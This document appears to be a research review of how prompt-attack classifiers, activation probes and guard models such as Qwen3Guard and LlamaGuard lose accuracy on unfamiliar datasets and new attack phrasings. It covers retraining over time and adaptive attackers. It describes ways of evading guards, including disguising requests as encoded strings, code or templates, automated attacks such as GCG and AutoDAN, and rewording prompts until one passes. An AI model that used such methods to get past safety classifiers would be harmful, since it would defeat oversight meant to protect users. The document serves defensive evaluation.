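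On five datasets that contain a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset being tested was left out of training, so single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop either.

An audit of the collection found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, but none of these were attacks. They were harmless text such as common instructions and email headers. When one dataset is held out, the copies in other datasets stay in the training data, which makes the held-out test slightly too easy. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap. The audit only looked across datasets, so it didn't count near-duplicates within each one, which raise cross-validation scores.

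New phrasing accounts for only part of the drop. All the password attacks are in Mosscap, so leaving it out removes a whole kind of attack from training. The datasets may also follow different rules about what counts as malicious, and a classifier can't learn a rule from data that doesn't follow it. The drop is still a fair measure of how a classifier's performance changes on data from a new source.

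The detection rate on a held-out dataset can depend heavily on which dataset it is. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out of training. The repetitive prompts in AdvBench may have taught the probe little about the more varied ones in HarmBench. But some HarmBench requests come with a passage of context, which could make them harder to recognise.

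### Holding out whole categories

Fomin also removed all the datasets in a category at once.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by a further 2.6 points and AUROC by 2.8. The largest drop was on harmful requests, because AdvBench and HarmBench are the only datasets of that kind and closely resemble each other. But they hold fewer than 1% of the prompts, so the smaller drop on harmless prompts added far more mistakes. Training on another dataset from the same category had hardly helped with jailbreaks and indirect injections. One set of email injections gained 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were left out of training. A shared category name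 such as "jailbreak" is therefore a poor guide to whether training on one dataset will help with another.

### Seven remedies that did not work

Fomin tried seven ways of getting more out of the same data, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | What it does | Change on held-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Favours features from which a second classifier can't tell the dataset | +0.4 |
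| Projection | Removes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weights of 1/n | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Weights of 1/√n | Partly evens out the datasets | −0.5 |
| Category weights | Evens out the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Evens out malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Deleting shortcuts | Sets the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

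Projecting out 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points), so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry some information about harm. Removing those dataset-identifying directions produced a gain of 21.4 points on one set of injections and a loss of 34.4 on another.

Reweighting failed for the simpler reason that it changes the balance between sources but adds no new phrasings. With weights of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in a source, each of the 520 AdvBench prompts counts about 19 times as much as one of the 10,114 in Mosscap, which has much the same effect as copying it 19 times. Fomin did not search the possible settings exhaustively, and none of the remedies involved collecting more data.

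A threshold chosen on familiar data also transfers badly. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the held-out datasets. Over all of them together, a threshold of 0.01 was best, giving an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.79 at the usual threshold of 0.5. A developer who can't retrain for a new source may therefore still improve the classifier's performance on it by labelling a few hundred of its prompts and resetting the threshold.

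### New prompts for existing guards

The same weakness may affect guard models already in use. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts written by Young. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

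These accuracies depend partly on the share of harmless prompts in each set, which was about 38% for the public prompts but only 7% for the new ones. A guard that passes nearly everything will score much worse on the new set even if it is no worse at spotting attacks. The last two columns below correct for this by estimating recall, on the assumption that each guard was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets.

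| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

This correction removes most of LlamaGuard's 26-point drop but hardly changes Qwen3Guard's. Qwen3Guard's drop is also too large to be explained by the small sample, since the margin of error on 145 prompts is about eight points. That margin could explain all of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's drop.

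That model's small gap is also weak evidence that it generalises well. It blocked about half of the harmful prompts and let through 12.5%, so it apparently gave no usable verdict on more than a third. Young found that it sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. It also blocked about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

Young suggests that guards such as Qwen3Guard may have trained on the public prompts (contamination), but says this can't be proved. The new prompts were also harder. Many public prompts are open requests for something like malware, while in one of the new ones a person who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into its customer's database. Some real employees would ask much the same thing. Difficulty varied a lot even among the public prompts. Across all the guards, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the plain requests of JailbreakBench and 55% to 57% on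 two public collections of jailbreaks, compared with 77% to 97% on the five main kinds of new prompt.

Young wrote the new prompts to get past guard models, so they aren't a random sample of what attackers will try. Testing Qwen3Guard on new prompts in the plain style of JailbreakBench would distinguish between the two explanations. If it did well, contamination would be unlikely.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) compares 100 unsafe prompts from the Aegis dataset with three disguised versions of each: as an encoded string, as computer code and inside a template. LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of the plain prompts and substantially fewer of the disguised ones. The difference must come from the disguise, since the underlying requests were identical.

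### What does a more varied training set buy?

If reweighting old data doesn't help, an alternative is to add data from other sources. Rao and colleagues tested the reverse by removing one source at a time from WildGuard's training data. The table gives F1 on prompts and the number of rows removed, which is calculated from the published counts.

| Source left out | Rows removed | Average of five public tests | WildGuardMix jailbreak-style test prompts |
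|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.1 | 85.5 |
| Generated jailbreak-style prompts | 40,356 (47%) | 84.6 | 77.1 |
| Generated plain prompts | 31,523 (36%) | 83.6 | 85.7 |
| Prompts written by annotators | 9,491 (11%) | 84.8 | 84.5 |
| Real user prompts | 1,888 (2%) | 83.9 | 84.6 |

Removing the smallest source lowered the public average by 2.2 points, more than removing the largest did, so the number of rows doesn't explain how valuable each source was. Almost all of the 2.2-point drop came from one of the five public tests, ToxicChat, where the score fell by 10.3 points. Likewise, the generated jailbreaks helped most on test jailbreaks from the same process. Each source mainly helped with prompts like its own, so these results don't show that training on varied sources helps with attacks unlike any of them.

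Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added data. Their guard did poorly on openly harmful instructions, which were rare in its training data. Adding 1,000 examples of these raised F1 by 7.8 points on the test set that contained them and lowered it by 0.2 points on another. A developer who knows what is missing can therefore fill the gap with little extra data, at least when examples already exist.

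The benefit of adding paraphrases seems to level off quickly. Lee and colleagues found that one paraphrase per example improved their router's results on the six separate test sets, but further paraphrases added almost nothing. They suspect the paraphrases were too alike. They ran training only once for each setting other than the default, so they could have missed small gains.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) gives a counter-example in which training on one kind of attack was enough. Its defence works inside a language model, selecting some of the attention heads (the parts that move information between words) and changing their strength. The researchers trained the defence on plain harmful requests, on jailbreaks written by people, on attacks from GCG (a program that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply), or on all three.

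| Harmful training data | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| GCG attacks only | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% |

The version trained only on plain requests, with no jailbreaks, probably generalised well because the language model had already learned to refuse harmful requests and the defence only had to strengthen that behaviour. A separate prompt classifier may have no such behaviour to strengthen, so this result probably doesn't apply to one. It may be more relevant to probes, which also depend on what the monitored model has learned, though Fomin's probes did not generalise nearly as well.

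None of these experiments varied the diversity of sources while holding the amount of data fixed. For a safety classifier, the closest was Sharma and colleagues' experiment, which compared few and many kinds of transformation using a fixed amount of training text. But the transformations rewrote requests from the same generated pool, so the experiment tested variety of wording and technique, not source. Peng and colleagues also kept the number of rows equal, but they compared variants with exact copies.

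### Retraining as attacks change

A developer doesn't have to anticipate every attack phrasing if the classifier can learn from new ones as they appear. *JailbreaksOverTime* tested this with jailbreaks and harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The researchers gave almost every jailbreak a different harmful request so that the detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter detector on the first month of data and tested it on the later months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

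They then retrained the detector every week on everything collected so far. With correct labels for all the new prompts, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% without retraining. It did equally well with self-training, in which each week's detector labelled the following week's prompts and the next detector trained on those labels as if they were correct.

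Self-training worked because the attacks changed slowly. Most new prompts used wrappers that the detector already recognised, and it could learn slightly different ones before they became common. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate in less favourable conditions.

| Starting point | No retraining | Weekly, correct labels | Weekly, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
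| One month of labelled data | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of labelled data | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| One month, training only the final layer | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

The detector in the last row resembles a probe. It did as well as full fine-tuning when trained on correct labels, but training it on its own labels didn't help. Its results varied by about two points between runs even without retraining, so self-training may not have caused harm in the last two rows.

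The researchers also tried to save computing by retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about, but recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. Uncertain prompts are worth sending to a reviewer, but they are a poor choice for self-training because they are the ones a classifier is most likely to mislabel.

The self-trained detector caught 99.7% of familiar attacks as they gradually changed, but it missed most attacks that were unlike anything in the dataset. The researchers generated 1,600 prompts with AutoDAN, another program that writes jailbreaks automatically, and 1,200 with GCG. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a language model, the detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks. The exact percentages are uncertain because the prompts came from only 32 AutoDAN and 24 GCG attack strings, each attached to 50 requests. Self-training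 couldn't have corrected the problem, because the detector would have labelled most of the new attacks harmless and then trained on those labels.

### Unfamiliar attacks and adaptive attackers

In all these tests, the attackers were not trying to get past the classifier being tested, or at least did not see its verdicts. *JailbreaksOverTime* states this as an assumption. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, sends a prompt, sees whether the classifier blocks it, and rewords it until it gets through.

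If a classifier misses a share m of new phrasings, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets past it is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If attempts were independent and a classifier caught 95% of new phrasings, an attacker would have a 51% chance of getting at least one through in 14 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. If it caught 99.7%, the attacker would need about 230 and 1,000 attempts for the same chances. Real attempts aren't independent, since many are small changes to the last one. This can slow an attacker down, but an attacker who learns from each verdict can also do much better than random guessing. A prompt that gets past the classifier still has to work on the language model.

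Fomin makes the same distinction, warning that a probe that performs almost as well on held-out datasets as on familiar ones may still be easy to evade on purpose. As evidence, Fomin cites Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Live red-teaming comes closer to this threat, because people can change their approach after each refusal. A developer who reuses recorded attacks to test a new classifier loses that advantage. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on 7,000 exchanges from unfamiliar attackers, but those attackers couldn't respond to the probe's verdicts.
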